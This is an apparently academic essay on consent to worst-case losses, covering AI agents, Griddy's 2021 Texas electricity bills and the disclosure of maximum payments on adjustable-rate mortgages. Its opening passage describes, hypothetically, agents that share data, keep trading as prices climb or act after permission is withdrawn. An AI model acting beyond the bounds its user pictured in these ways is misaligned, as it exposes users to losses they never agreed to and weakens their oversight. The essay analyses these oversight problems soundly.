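The critics have a newer argument based on AI agents. In March 2026, thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia to identify the main security and privacy problems with such agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the group's conclusion that existing consent mechanisms are built around a single event, in which a person agrees to an action, the action happens and the consent is used up. An agent's task, however, may involve many steps, with retries and fallbacks when something fails. An agent asked to book a table may give the user's address to one service, fail to get a reservation and try another, but the first service will already have the address.

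Their example concerns data, and a disclosure can't be taken back the way a payment can be returned. But some financial steps are just as hard to undo. Suppose a user tells an agent to swap one shareholding for another. The agent sells the first, fails to buy the second at the expected price and keeps trying as the price climbs. Each step falls within her instruction, yet she never pictured being left with neither shareholding. Withdrawing permission may not help her immediately because, as Jenkins and colleagues note, other agents involved in the task may continue as if the permission still applied.

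Those who hold this view argue that asking the user to approve every step would not solve the problem, because people faced with endless cookie banners learned to click without reading. They suggest that the agent could ask for approval only when it departs from its expected path, and that developers could build fixed checks around particular actions. Where to set the threshold remains an open question, and a check for unusual behaviour would miss dangerous trades that look routine.

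Defenders of acceptance can reply that the user wanted the agent to have discretion, since an agent that needed instructions for every possible failure would save her no work. This is a good answer for decisions about how to carry out the task, such as which seller to use or when to place an order, but it is less convincing for decisions about how much she could lose. A user can let an agent choose which shares to buy without thinking that she has also let it decide how much of her money to risk.

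Holding the provider responsible is harder when there are several. Jenkins and colleagues observe that one agent may combine a model, tools and services from different companies, so it may be unclear which of them controlled the step that caused the loss. The company that could prevent a faulty price feed at the lowest cost is probably not the one best placed to prevent a reckless trading strategy cheaply.

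### Where the positions part

Hardly any defenders or critics of acceptance think that customers read the terms, and few on either side object to every limit. The two sides disagree about five things, and evidence could help to settle most of them.

- Can people grasp a worst case when someone tells them about it plainly? If one sentence with a dollar figure is enough, better warnings would meet much of the criticism and a ban would be hard to justify. Studies of forty-page contracts can't settle this. Researchers would have to show people the figure and later ask them what they could lose.

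- Can they react in time? A customer who fully understood the risk when she signed may have an hour to respond when it arrives. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, a view of what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An agent may also act faster than any person can review. The less the user can do in the time available, the stronger the case for making the provider stop the loss.

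- Do caps work at a tolerable cost? If the chance of the $2,000 charge were 0.5% a month, limiting the customer's share to $500 would cost the company $7.50 a month, and the plan could still undercut the fixed price by $4.50. At 1% the same cap costs $15 and wipes out the saving. The answer will differ from product to product, and it depends on whether the company can pay when everyone reaches the cap together.

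- Does an agent's discretion change what the user agreed to? Those who say no treat the agent's choices as the service she ordered. Those who say yes think that permission to choose covers only outcomes of roughly the kind she had in mind, so that a wider range of possible actions calls for a clearer limit on the money at risk.

- Who should carry what remains? Some losses will get past any warning, check or cap, and sometimes no one could have prevented them at a reasonable price. The user has a claim to the gains, which is a reason to leave such losses with her. The provider can spread them, which is a reason to move them, although its other customers will then pay part of the bill. Calabresi's test offers less help here than elsewhere, because it looks for the party who could have avoided the loss most cheaply, and the choice becomes one about fairness and who can bear the blow.

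## Electricity: what Griddy's customers were told and could control

Griddy's customers could check the price of electricity on their phones at any time, and in February 2021 the company urged them to leave before prices rose further. Many still ran up bills of thousands of dollars. Their experience helps show whether people who know about a risk can manage it by monitoring it.

Griddy charged $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price of electricity without a markup. It took payment by automatic debit, and its app showed current prices and forecasts. The prices came from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator, and could change every five minutes. State rules capped them at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

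An average home uses a little more than 1,000 kWh a month, according to an energy researcher in The Texas Tribune (2021), or slightly over 30 kWh a day. At 6 cents per kWh, a typical wholesale price before the storm, 30 kWh cost $1.80. At the cap of $9 per kWh, they cost $270. A 30-day month at the typical price comes to $54, but four days at the cap raise it to about $1,127, even if the household uses no more power than usual. In cold weather, homes with electric heating use far more. FOX6's *Griddy customer unable to switch provider stuck with $17,000 electric bill* describes a bill for three meters over five days. At $9 per kWh, $17,000 would cover about 380 kWh a day across the three meters.

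### What the website disclosed

Griddy stated on its website that the highest possible price was $9 per kWh and that this had "only ever happened 0.005% of the time", according to Legal Planet's *Getting Down to the Nitty Griddy*. The price was below the Texas average (6.8 cents) 96.9% of the time.

Texas sued Griddy on 28 February 2021 for deceptive trade practices. The state alleged in its petition that Griddy had played down the cap as something "that happens 0.005% of the time", and that it had said price spikes occurred both 0.6% and 0.06% of the time. Griddy told the Star-Telegram that it disagreed with the state's claims, and the case settled before any court ruled on them.

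Suppose that each percentage describes time spent at the cap, and that a home uses 30 kWh a day, spread evenly:

| Share of the time | Time per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 26 minutes | $5 |
| 0.06% | 5.3 hours | $59 |
| 0.6% | 53 hours | $591 |

The lower two rows are upper limits, because a price spike may not reach the cap. The two limits still differ tenfold, and a customer who saw both percentages could not have known which to plan for.

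Even a correct percentage would have misled most readers, because it is an average over time and customers pay for particular days. To estimate a bill from "$9 per kWh, 0.005% of the time", a customer would have to know how much power she uses in a day, multiply it by the price and guess how long a spike could last. The duration matters most, and such a small percentage makes it look negligible. Hours at the cap come in clusters, since a power shortage can last as long as the cold weather that caused it. At a rate of 0.005%, it would take 55 years to accumulate one full day at the cap. Customers would have learned far more from a sentence such as "a day at the maximum price would cost a typical home about $270, and a storm could last several days".

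### A smaller shock in August 2019

Some customers had already learned this from their bills in August 2019, when extreme heat briefly pushed the wholesale price past $9,000. FOX 4's *Some Texas electric customers see sticker shock after heat wave* found Griddy customers paying almost $600 for 16 days of power. Others paid between $100 and $200 a day, according to CBS News' *Griddy Customers Report Dramatic Spike In Electric Bills During August*.

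Griddy's customers could watch the price and still run up large bills. Stanley Philip said he regularly checked his family's usage on his phone, where the rates refreshed every two and a half minutes (Edsitty, 2019, *$400 bill for half a month*). He saw the price climbing but still owed nearly $400 by the middle of the month, and then switched supplier. David Brooks had been a customer for eight days when his charges passed $350, according to Click2Houston's *Griddy customers upset over electricity prices during recent heat wave*. His credit union then blocked further debits, which protected his bank balance but would not have cancelled anything he owed.

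The 2019 heat wave gave customers good reason to take the risk seriously, but it may also have led them to underestimate it. Someone who had paid an extra $300 then and decided she could live with that had learned little about whether she could live with a $3,000 bill. People who joined later had no such experience. Savannah Thigpen, who was interviewed during the storm for 6abc's *$600 for 2 days of power?* (2021), had signed up only the previous November.

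### The storm and the attempt to leave

As the storm approached, the wholesale price rose from 5 or 6 cents per kWh to $1 or more. Griddy's chief executive, Michael Fallquist, then decided to ask customers to leave. The Electricity Forum's *Electricity retailer Griddy's unusual plea to Texas customers* quotes him calling this one of the company's hardest decisions. Griddy's text message advised everyone except a "Griddy energy-saving expert" to switch immediately. Fortune (2021) reported that 20% of customers had switched by Sunday 14 February. That is roughly 5,800 of the company's 29,000 customers.

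The next day, 15 February, the state's regulator made the risk much worse for everyone who remained. The wholesale price had at times dropped to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, even though ERCOT was cutting off power to large parts of the state. The commissioners reasoned that the price should be at its highest during a shortage, and ordered ERCOT to make it reflect this one. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021), signed on 16 February, kept that instruction but withdrew another that would have raised prices for hours that had already passed. Electricity for a home using 30 kWh a day would cost $36 a day at $1,200 per megawatt-hour and $270 at $9,000. Customers could not have predicted the regulator's decision by watching the weather and the app.

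The second order also shows that $9 per kWh was a less certain maximum than Griddy's website suggested. Once generators had earned a certain amount in a year, the rules replaced the cap of $9,000 per MWh with one that was meant to be lower, the greater of $2,000 per MWh and 50 times the price of natural gas. Generators were close to that threshold, and gas had become extremely expensive. At the gas price on 17 February, the replacement cap would have been $17,957 per MWh, according to S&P Global, or about $539 for a day's use of 30 kWh. The commission suspended the rule before the replacement cap took effect.

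Customers who wanted to leave Griddy needed another retailer to take them, and several had stopped accepting new customers. A retailer that signed up a household at a fixed price of 10 cents per kWh would collect $3 for 30 kWh, but might pay $270 for that power unless it had bought it in advance. Leaving was therefore hardest when it would have saved customers the most money. Ty Williams, who received the $17,000 bill, said many retailers told him a switch would take at least a week. Hector Torres, an energy trader who used Griddy at home, spent days looking for a company that would take him, according to Nexus Media News. Michelle Squires told the Star-Telegram that she could not leave until she had paid her balance in full. Griddy took $800 from her bank account before she found another supplier, and she asked her bank to stop further payments that would have brought the total above $4,000.

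Even Pat Wood III, a former chair of the Public Utility Commission who had helped set up the deregulated market, followed the advice to leave Griddy, and he got out in time. Texas Monthly's *Griddy argues it was, in fact, a champion of consumers* (2021) calls him the ideal Griddy customer because his house had solar panels, storage batteries and a thermostat that responded to prices.

ERCOT removed Griddy from the market on 26 February for not paying its bills, and moved Griddy's last 10,000 customers to other suppliers (McWilliams, 2021, *Electric firm Griddy loses access to Texas grid, customers shifted to rivals*). On these figures, about 13,000 customers left between 14 and 26 February, many presumably after the most expensive days.

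### How much a household can save by using less

Customers who couldn't leave Griddy could only use less electricity. Thigpen lived alone in a one-bedroom apartment and said she was doing all she could to conserve, but she still owed more than $600 after two days. A couple in Fortune's report stopped using their dishwasher and laundry machines and used hardly any lighting after dark. They still heated their home because they had a five-month-old baby, and Griddy told them to expect a bill of more than $3,000.

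Researchers do not seem to have published a study of how Griddy's customers responded to prices, but studies of similar tariffs suggest that these stories are typical. *Field Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Pricing on Residential Electricity Conservation* (Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle, 2023) describes an experiment that raised prices for Texas households during the peak hours of the hottest days. They used 14% less electricity in those hours, mostly by running less air conditioning. The same percentage cut would reduce a day's charge from $270 to $232.

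Bobbio, Brandkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Price Responsive Demand in Britain's Electricity Market*, found a larger response among British households whose tariff followed wholesale prices. A 1% rise in price reduced their consumption by 0.26% on average, but by only 0.10% in homes without an electric car, solar panels or other low-carbon technology. If those rates held from 6 cents to $9 per kWh, the average household would cut its use by 73% and the household without such technology by 40%. Their bills for the day would be about $72 and $163, instead of the usual $1.80. This calculation probably overstates the cuts, since the British customers had chosen the tariff, knew each price a day ahead and never paid more than 35 pence per kWh.

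But small cuts in each household's electricity use can matter a great deal to the grid. Bobbio and colleagues estimate that Texas could have avoided the outages if 44% of electricity users had responded to the price. That is a serious argument for variable prices as a way to keep the grid stable, but a household that helps prevent outages can still face a bill it can't pay.

In normal times, customers gain little from watching prices. Allcott (2011) evaluated the first programme to charge US households hourly market prices and put the benefit at $10 per household per year, or 1% to 2% of their electricity costs. Customers could reasonably stop checking an app when the benefit is so small.

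Alerts can also be wrong. When a data error made the wholesale price jump in 2019, Griddy texted customers to ignore it because it assumed ERCOT would correct the price. ERCOT let the price stand, and Griddy covered the cost, as BloombergQuint's *Blunder That Sent Power Prices Surging 24,000% Ends Up on Bills* reported. Griddy could not have covered several days of prices at the cap.

An AI agent would watch prices better than a person with a phone. It could switch off a water heater within seconds of a price change and apply to every other retailer at once. But it could not have kept a baby warm without using power, or made those retailers accept a new customer.

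### Griddy's side, and what the totals omit

Griddy could reasonably argue that it had served its customers well before the storm. Texas Monthly reports that they paid about 13% less per kWh on average than other consumers, and the company put their total savings at $17 million between its launch in spring 2017 and February 2021. Some remained loyal, including a former customer who wrote to the Star-Telegram praising "the beauty of wholesale electricity" and the freedom of having no contract. Griddy said it made no profit from the spike, and it offered customers five months to pay.

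Griddy blamed the regulator for the size of the bills. "The market is supposed to set the prices, not political appointees," it said in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune. S&P Global (2021) reported Fallquist's further complaint that ERCOT had kept the price at the cap for longer than necessary. The independent market monitor also concluded that ERCOT had exceeded its instructions, S&P Global reported, but the commission refused to change the prices afterwards. Locke Lord's *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders* (2024) explains that the state's Supreme Court held in June 2024 that the commission had acted within its authority. Griddy may be right that officials made the storm more expensive, but its customers had agreed to pay whatever price ERCOT set, so they carried the risk of bad official decisions as well as bad weather.

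When Griddy filed for bankruptcy in March 2021, the Texas Attorney General said that about 24,000 former customers owed it $29.1 million, or roughly $1,200 each. The total debt is more than the $17 million that Griddy said its customers had saved, but comparing the two gives only a rough idea of whether customers lost money on the plan. The $29.1 million excludes what Griddy had already debited, so customers' storm bills were higher than that. It also includes power that they would have had to buy from some supplier anyway. The $17 million includes savings by people who left before the storm. Neither total shows how individual households fared. A customer since 2017 might have saved more than the storm cost them, while someone who joined in November 2020 had hardly any savings to offset their storm bill.

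A single storm in about four years is also weak evidence of the long-run average. If savings continued at the same rate, they would exceed $29.1 million after about seven years, so the plan could be cheaper on average if such storms came less than once every seven years or so. It would still be a bad choice for a household that couldn't pay $1,200 at short notice.

### The settlement and HB 16

In July 2021, the United States Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas approved a settlement in which Griddy admitted no liability. The court's *Order (A) Approving and Authorizing Debtor to Enter into Settlement Agreement* (2021) treated customers differently depending on whether they had already paid. Customers who still owed money were released from the debt unless they voted against the bankruptcy plan or opted out. Those who had paid for power used from 13 to 19 February had to file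 a claim on time and join the company's other creditors, with no guarantee of getting everything back. Customers whose automatic debits went through were therefore worse off than those whose debits failed or were blocked by their banks.

An injunction barred Griddy from collecting payments unless its website and advertising clearly stated the price cap and that prices could reach it during severe weather or other disasters. Griddy also had to disclose the likelihood and size of price increases, based on past prices in Texas. This was better than giving only a percentage, but customers would still have had to work out their bill from a unit price. Nobody learned whether the new wording would have worked, because Griddy was winding up and the state was about to ban its product.

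From 1 September 2021, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the regulation of certain retail electric products* (HB 16) banned retailers from offering homes and small businesses any plan with a "direct pass-through" of ERCOT's real-time prices. The ban rests on its sponsor's view, given in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), that wholesale plans carried "too much risk to expect average consumers to manage". Lawmakers passed the bill by 123 to 24 in the final House vote and 29 to 2 in the Senate.

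Larger customers may still buy such a plan if they first sign a statement, in bold type, accepting responsibility for the charges. The statement warns that a bill may be "multiple times higher" in a month of high wholesale prices. In the example of four days at the cap, the month's energy costs about 21 times as much as usual, but a manager who signs the form might easily imagine three or four times as much. The form has no space for a dollar figure, and nobody has to check whether the business could pay. It is probably more useful as proof that the customer accepted the risk than as an explanation of how large the risk is.

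The ban's wording also doesn't closely match the danger. A plan that passed on real-time prices up to a ceiling of 50 cents per kWh would probably still be illegal, although it would have limited the charge for a 30 kWh day to $15. A plan tied to prices set the day before might be legal even without a ceiling.

### Variable prices under a ceiling

Economists can favour variable prices without defending Griddy's version. Marginal Revolution's *Texas utilities should have had more dynamic pricing* (2021) calls it "very extreme", and Energy Central's *Did Griddy Just Write an Obituary to Dynamic Pricing?* points out that a retailer can combine hourly prices with caps. A wholesale price cap can't replace a retail one, because it is set high to attract generators during a shortage. The Dallas Express reports that Texas has since lowered its wholesale cap to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, but 30 kWh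 at that price would still cost $150.

In Britain, Octopus Energy sells a tariff with a ceiling meant for households. As Octopus Energy's *Agile Octopus* explains, the price changes every half hour, customers see the next day's prices the evening before, and they never pay more than 100 pence per kWh. At that price, 30 kWh cost £30. Octopus Energy's *Agile pricing explained* gives the formula, before tax, as

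min(D × W + P, 95)

where W is the wholesale price in pence, D is a regional multiplier of about 2 and P is a surcharge that applies only between 4 and 7 p.m. With a multiplier of 2.2, the ceiling takes effect outside peak hours once the wholesale price passes about 43 pence. The company says wholesale prices can exceed 200 pence, and it then sells power for less than half of what it pays.

Unlike an alert, this ceiling protects customers while they are asleep. But it limits the price per kWh, not the total bill, so a home that used 100 kWh on a freezing day could still owe £100. The company can also raise the ceiling, which was 35 pence in 2021, when Bobbio and colleagues collected their data, and has nearly tripled since.

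European law relies more on information and choice. The European Union (2024) defines a dynamic contract as one that reflects price changes in the spot markets. According to a summary by the European Union, customers with smart meters have a right to such a contract from every supplier with more than 200,000 customers, and a right to a fixed-price contract as well. Large suppliers there must therefore offer a product similar to the one Texas banned. They must explain the risks clearly before a customer signs, but the rules on these contracts do not require a price ceiling. The European Commission's *On market-based electricity supply prices, effective retail market competition* (2026) describes hybrid contracts, part fixed and part variable, for people who want some of the savings without full exposure to spot prices.

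Bobbio and colleagues oppose price caps because a cap can bankrupt the supplier and removes the incentive to save power when saving is most valuable. They would instead require suppliers to buy each household's expected consumption in advance. Suppose a supplier has bought 30 kWh for a household's day at 10 cents per kWh, and the market price then jumps to $9 per kWh. If the household uses 25 kWh, it sells the other 5 back at the market price and ends the day $42 ahead. If it uses exactly 30, it pays $3. If it needs 50 because of the cold, it pays $183. Bobbio and colleagues conclude that price swings would be "purely advantageous" to consumers, but this holds only for households that stay within the expected amount. They also suggest limiting a household's rate to double what it paid in the same month of the previous year, which would also protect households that use more than expected.

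## Mortgages: whether borrowers understand how far payments can rise

Griddy gave its customers a maximum price per kilowatt-hour and left them to work out the bill. Since 2011, US mortgage lenders have had to state in dollars the highest monthly payment that a variable-rate loan could require. Researchers have shown people such figures and then asked what the loan could cost, which is a fairly direct test of whether people understand a disclosed worst case. Mortgage payments usually rise over months or years, so borrowers have more time to react than Griddy's customers had. But the commitment can last 30 years, and a borrower who cannot pay may lose her home.

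### How a payment rises

On an adjustable-rate mortgage, the lender recalculates the interest rate on set dates by adding a margin to an index. The index is a published market rate, such as the yield on US Treasury bills. The margin is a fixed number of percentage points written into the contract. If the index is 0.75% and the margin is 2.25 points, the borrower pays 3%. At each payment reset, the lender calculates the monthly payment that would clear the remaining debt on schedule at the new rate. Many loans have a fixed rate for the first three to ten years.

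Caps limit the increase. A periodic cap limits how far the rate can move at one reset, and a lifetime cap limits how far it can ever rise. Take a loan of $300,000 over 30 years that starts at 3%, with a periodic cap of two points and a lifetime cap of five. If the index jumps to 7%, the index plus the margin comes to 9.25%, but the caps hold the rate to these steps:

| Stage | Rate | Monthly payment on the full balance |
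|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | $1,265 |
| First reset | 5% | $1,610 |
| Second reset | 7% | $1,996 |
| Third reset | 8% | $2,201 |

The last payment is 74% higher than the first. The table slightly overstates the later payments because a real borrower would have repaid some of the debt by then. If her rate stayed at 3% for five years and then jumped to 8%, she would owe about $266,700 and pay about $2,059 a month. The lender can calculate a maximum payment on the day she signs. First Tech's *Consumer handbook on adjustable-rate mortgages* encourages borrowers to ask for this figure, and its checklist includes the highest possible minimum payment after one, three and five years.

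### Loans whose balance can grow

An option mortgage lets the borrower choose how much to pay each month, down to a minimum that may not cover the interest. The lender adds the unpaid interest to the debt, which is called negative amortization. *Quantitative Testing of Integrated Mortgage Loan Disclosure Forms*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's plans for a study of disclosure forms, describes a hypothetical loan of this kind for $214,000 at 4.125%, with a first payment of $400. The first month's interest is $736, so the debt grows by $336.

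A borrower who paid $400 a month for five years at that rate would owe about $236,300. If she then had to clear the debt over the remaining 25 years, her payment would more than triple, to about $1,264. Interest rates would not have moved, so she could not have predicted the increase by watching them. The house in the example cost $240,000, so a small fall in its price would leave her owing more than it was worth, and she would then struggle to refinance.

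Many Canadians' mortgage debts stopped shrinking in 2022, even though the borrowers had not chosen to make a minimum payment. About three-quarters of Canadian variable-rate mortgages had payments fixed for the whole term, usually five years. When rates rise on such a loan, more of each payment goes to interest and less to reducing the debt. The trigger rate is the rate at which interest takes the entire payment. A loan of C$300,000 over 30 years at 1.5% costs about C$1,035 a month, and the Bank of Canada (2022) put the trigger rate for a new loan on those terms at 4.2%. By the end of October 2022, typical variable rates had reached about 5.1%. At that rate, interest on C$300,000 is C$1,275 a month, which is more than the whole payment.

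The central bank's staff estimated that about half of these fixed-payment loans, or nearly 13% of all Canadian mortgages, had reached their trigger rates by then. That was an upper limit, since some borrowers had made extra payments or switched to a fixed rate. Some lenders raised the payment automatically, some let the debt grow, and others contacted borrowers early to offer a fixed rate or ask for a lump sum. Where lenders raised payments, the median increase would have been at most about 5%, but a household that had borrowed at 1.5% over 30 years would have faced an increase of about 20%. Each contract specified the borrower's trigger rate, yet the staff expected the increase to surprise some households. A borrower could easily have read "4.2%" without realizing that her debt would stop shrinking at that rate.

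Canadian interest rates peaked in 2023 and began to fall in 2024, which has helped some borrowers more than others. The Bank of Canada (2025) projected that people with variable payments who renewed in 2025 or 2026 would pay about 5% to 7% less on average than in December 2024. Those with five-year fixed rates would pay 15% to 20% more. About 60% of all borrowers renewing in those two years faced higher payments, according to CP24's *60 per cent of Canadians could face higher mortgage payments by 2026* (2025).

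Even if rates have fallen by the end of the term, a borrower's payment can rise if the fixed payment did not reduce the debt. Suppose the household with the C$1,035 payment still owes the full C$300,000 when its five-year term ends. At 4% over the remaining 25 years, it would pay about C$1,584 a month, an increase of 53%. If the lender agreed to start a new 30-year schedule, the payment would be C$1,432, but the household would be in debt five years longer than planned. Borrowers who made extra payments during the term would face a smaller increase.

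### What borrowers knew about their own loans

In *Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?*, Bucks and Pence (2008), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, compared what borrowers and lenders reported about mortgages. They found that most borrowers knew the basic terms, but that those with adjustable rates often underestimated or did not know how much their rates could change. According to an earlier version, *Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?* (2006), the borrowers' answers came from a 2001 survey of 4,442 households, 238 of which had adjustable-rate mortgages. The lenders' answers came mainly from a separate survey by the Census Bureau.

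| Term of the loan | Borrowers' answers | Lenders' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cap below five points | 57% | 6% |
| Lifetime cap above 12 points, or no cap | 2% | 25% |
| Most common cap per reset | 1 point | 2 points |

In addition, 35% of the borrowers said they did not know their periodic cap, and 41% did not know the highest rate they could ever pay. On the $300,000 loan, a borrower who thought the cap was one point would expect to pay at most $1,432 after the first reset, but the payment could reach $1,610.

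The surveys covered different households, so they cannot show which individuals were wrong. Lenders' data were also missing for about half of the mortgages in the Census Bureau's survey. Some borrowers may have understood the caps when they signed and forgotten them later. Still, a gap as large as the one between 57% and 6% is hard to explain by differences between the samples alone, especially when so many people admitted they did not know.

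For most of these borrowers, the mistake would not have been ruinous. Bucks and Pence simulated interest rates rising by two percentage points a year for two years. Payments rose by less than 5% of gross income for 68% of borrowers and by more than 10% of income for 9%. They estimated that about 11% of borrowers would be surprised to find their payments rising by more than 5% of income. It might therefore seem sensible for many borrowers not to learn their caps.

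But the borrowers who faced the largest increases relative to income were less likely to know their caps. *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, a later presentation by Pence, compared borrowers in the top and bottom halves of the income distribution. One in ten borrowers in the bottom half would see payments rise by more than 13% of income, compared with more than 6% in the top half. Yet 41% of the poorer borrowers did not know their periodic cap, compared with 25% of the richer ones. The share was also higher among those who could not have borrowed $3,000 from family or friends in an emergency (48%, against 33% of the others). Pence concluded that the main causes were poor financial literacy and a focus on the next few payments. She thought that disclosure could help with the first but not the second. A family that badly needs the lower starting payment may take the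 loan even if the form shows how far payments could rise.

### Whether a stated maximum gets through

Better forms improve understanding. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, ran an experiment for the US Federal Trade Commission with 819 people who had recently taken out mortgages. Half used the existing forms to answer questions about two invented loans and got 61% of the answers right. The other half used a redesigned form that put the main costs on its first page, and they got 80% right. People with good credit were confused by the existing forms too. Borrowers from prime lenders got 62.0% right on those forms, compared with 59.6% for borrowers from subprime lenders, who serve people with weaker credit.

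One loan ended with a large balloon payment, the cost most like a worst case. The redesigned form highlighted this payment, but 30% of people missed it with each form. All the loans had fixed rates, so the experiment did not test whether people could find the highest payment on an adjustable-rate loan. Lacko and Pappalardo suggested adding that figure to the first page of the form for such loans.

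At the time, a lender could follow the rules and still mislead a borrower about her future payments by calculating them from the index on the day of the loan, as if rates would never rise. In *Ineffective in Any Form*, Stark, Choplin and LeBoeuf (2013) showed 50 students forms that did this. One was based on a real loan, and its example payments were no higher than the first payment. Only 24% of the students expected the payment to be higher in three years, although it could nearly double.

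The Federal Reserve changed the rule after Congress passed a new disclosure law in 2008. The interim rule in the Federal Register (2010) required a table of rates and payments, along with a statement that borrowers might not be able to refinance. The table had to show the highest rate and payment possible in the first five years and over the life of the loan, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Federal Reserve Board revises disclosure requirements for closed-end mortgages*.

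Stark and colleagues also tested a newer closing form that stated the maximum payment. They told 48 students either the starting rate or the starting payment, without mentioning that it could change, and tracked their reading with a camera. The students earned a dollar for each term they remembered. Immediately afterwards, 38% recalled the maximum rate and 19% recalled the maximum payment. Another 42 students read the same form while the experimenter tried to chat with them, and 5% of them recalled the maximum payment. Stark, who has attended many property closings, says such conversation is common during signing. However, the students weren't buying homes, and a real borrower can take the form away and reread it.

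The closest test of a stated maximum is Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013), a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It involved 858 people in 20 places, roughly half of whom had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years. They answered questions with either the existing forms or new ones in front of them. Both sets contained the answer to a question about the highest possible monthly payment of principal and interest. The percentages who got it right were:

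| Group | Existing forms | New forms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| Adjustable-rate loans | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| More complicated loans | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| Recent borrowers | 13.0% | 43.5% |
| People with no recent mortgage | 16.0% | 42.5% |

The new forms tripled the overall share of correct answers, so presentation clearly matters. Recent experience of a mortgage made almost no difference. But even with the new forms, half the people looking at an adjustable loan could not state its highest payment. Nearly all (99.5%) knew that the interest rate could change, and the share was just as high with the existing forms. A lender could therefore show that its customers understood that their rates were variable, even though many of them did not know how high their payments could go.

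The test may understate what a careful borrower could learn, because people had only ten minutes for that part, which had 15 main questions. It may also overstate what borrowers notice on their own, because it asked people for the highest payment, and most real borrowers get no such prompt. The new forms took effect on 3 October 2015, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Federal Reserve Board has also concluded from disclosure tests that a design that works on paper may not work online.

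### What the EU's top court requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union has set a standard for what borrowers must be able to understand. In 2007 and 2008, Ruxandra Andriciuc and dozens of other Romanians took out loans in Swiss francs from a Romanian bank. They were paid in lei, the Romanian currency, but had to repay in francs, and by 2014 the franc had almost doubled in value against the leu. For illustration, a payment of 300 francs costs 600 lei when a franc is worth 2 lei, and 1,200 lei when it is worth 4. For a family earning 3,000 lei a month, the payment would rise from a fifth of its income to two-fifths.

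EU law generally prevents courts from reviewing the main terms of a consumer contract for unfairness if those terms are in plain, intelligible language. In *Andriciuc* (C-186/16, September 2017), which concerned foreign-currency loans, the EU Court of Justice held that a term meets this test only if, besides being grammatically clear, it allows average consumers who are reasonably well informed and observant to see that the currency may rise or fall and to assess the potentially significant effect on what they owe. The bank should at least explain how a severe fall in the borrower's own currency, and a rise in foreign interest rates, would affect the instalments.

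A warning that "exchange rates may fluctuate" would probably fail this test, and so would one that gave the size of a possible fall without explaining its effect on the borrower's payments. The standard is close to meaningful consent, because it includes the size of a serious loss. But it concerns what an average consumer *could* assess, so the bank does not have to check that a particular customer understood. If a term was unclear, a national court must still decide whether it was unfair, based on the circumstances when the borrower signed, including what the bank, with its expertise, would have known about possible currency movements.

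The American experiments show how hard this standard is to apply. If half of the people looking at a form can find the highest payment, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the average consumer can.

### Checking whether the borrower can pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States stopped relying on disclosure alone. Under the ability-to-repay rule, in force since January 2014, a mortgage lender must consider and verify such things as the borrower's income, debts and other obligations, and make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that she can repay. If the lender breaks the rule and later tries to foreclose, she can raise the breach in her defence. The rule protects borrowers who never read the disclosure form, as well as those who read it and take the loan out of desperation.

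Under the rule, a lender checking whether a borrower can afford an ordinary adjustable loan must calculate the payment using the introductory rate or the current index plus the margin, whichever is higher. If the $300,000 loan starts at 3% when the index is 4% and the margin is 2.25 points, the lender must use 6.25%, which makes the monthly payment about $1,847 instead of the $1,265 due at 3%.

The rule doesn't require lenders to test the worst case, though. If the index is 0.75% when the loan is made, the lender can assess the borrower at 3%, even though the rate may later reach 8%. A stricter standard applies to "qualified mortgages", which give lenders more legal protection. The terms of these loans can't allow the debt to grow, and the lender must generally assess the borrower at the highest rate possible in the first five years. But if the rate is fixed for seven years, the lender can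 use the starting rate, however high the rate could go in year eight.

Testing whether every borrower could afford payments at the lifetime cap would close this gap, but fewer people would qualify. If a lender limits mortgage payments to 30% of gross income, a household would need to earn about $4,200 a month to qualify for the $300,000 loan at 3%, but about $7,300 at 8%. Many households with incomes between those amounts would never see their rates reach 8%, and some could sell or refinance if they did. Borrowers who passed the test could also still struggle to pay after a divorce or job loss.

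Stark and colleagues prefer mandatory advice for borrowers who fail a financial literacy test. An independent counsellor would tell them whether the loan looked overpriced, unaffordable or risky, but they could still take it. A family that needs a low first payment could therefore ignore the advice.

### Households that a variable rate suits

An adjustable-rate mortgage can be a good choice for someone who understands it. Campbell and Cocco (2003), in *Household Risk Management and Optimal Mortgage Choice*, modelled how a household should choose between fixed and adjustable loans over its lifetime when income and inflation are uncertain. They found adjustable loans generally attractive, but less so for a cautious household with a large mortgage, an unsteady income or little chance of moving.

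Part of the reason is that a fixed payment is also risky. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed debt, so a borrower who locks in a high rate and then sees inflation fall has a heavier burden than she expected. Interest rates tend to follow inflation, so an adjustable loan largely avoids this problem, but its payments can rise sharply in the short run. Fixed rates also tend to cost more, and *Locking in the rate or staying flexible* (2026), a study of UK mortgages, points out that a longer fixed period makes it costly to move, refinance or repay early.

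The same cap can be acceptable for one family and dangerous for another. If the monthly payment rises from $1,265 to $2,201, the increase takes an extra 9% of gross income from a household earning $10,000 a month and an extra 23% from one earning $4,000.

Variable rates can also prevent defaults. *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (Fuster and Willen, 2012) studied US loans between 2005 and 2011 whose rates were fixed for several years and then began to adjust. The borrowers paid only interest for the first ten years, so a fall in the rate from 6% to 3% would halve the payment. Rates fell after the financial crisis, so most resets in those years reduced payments, often by a lot.

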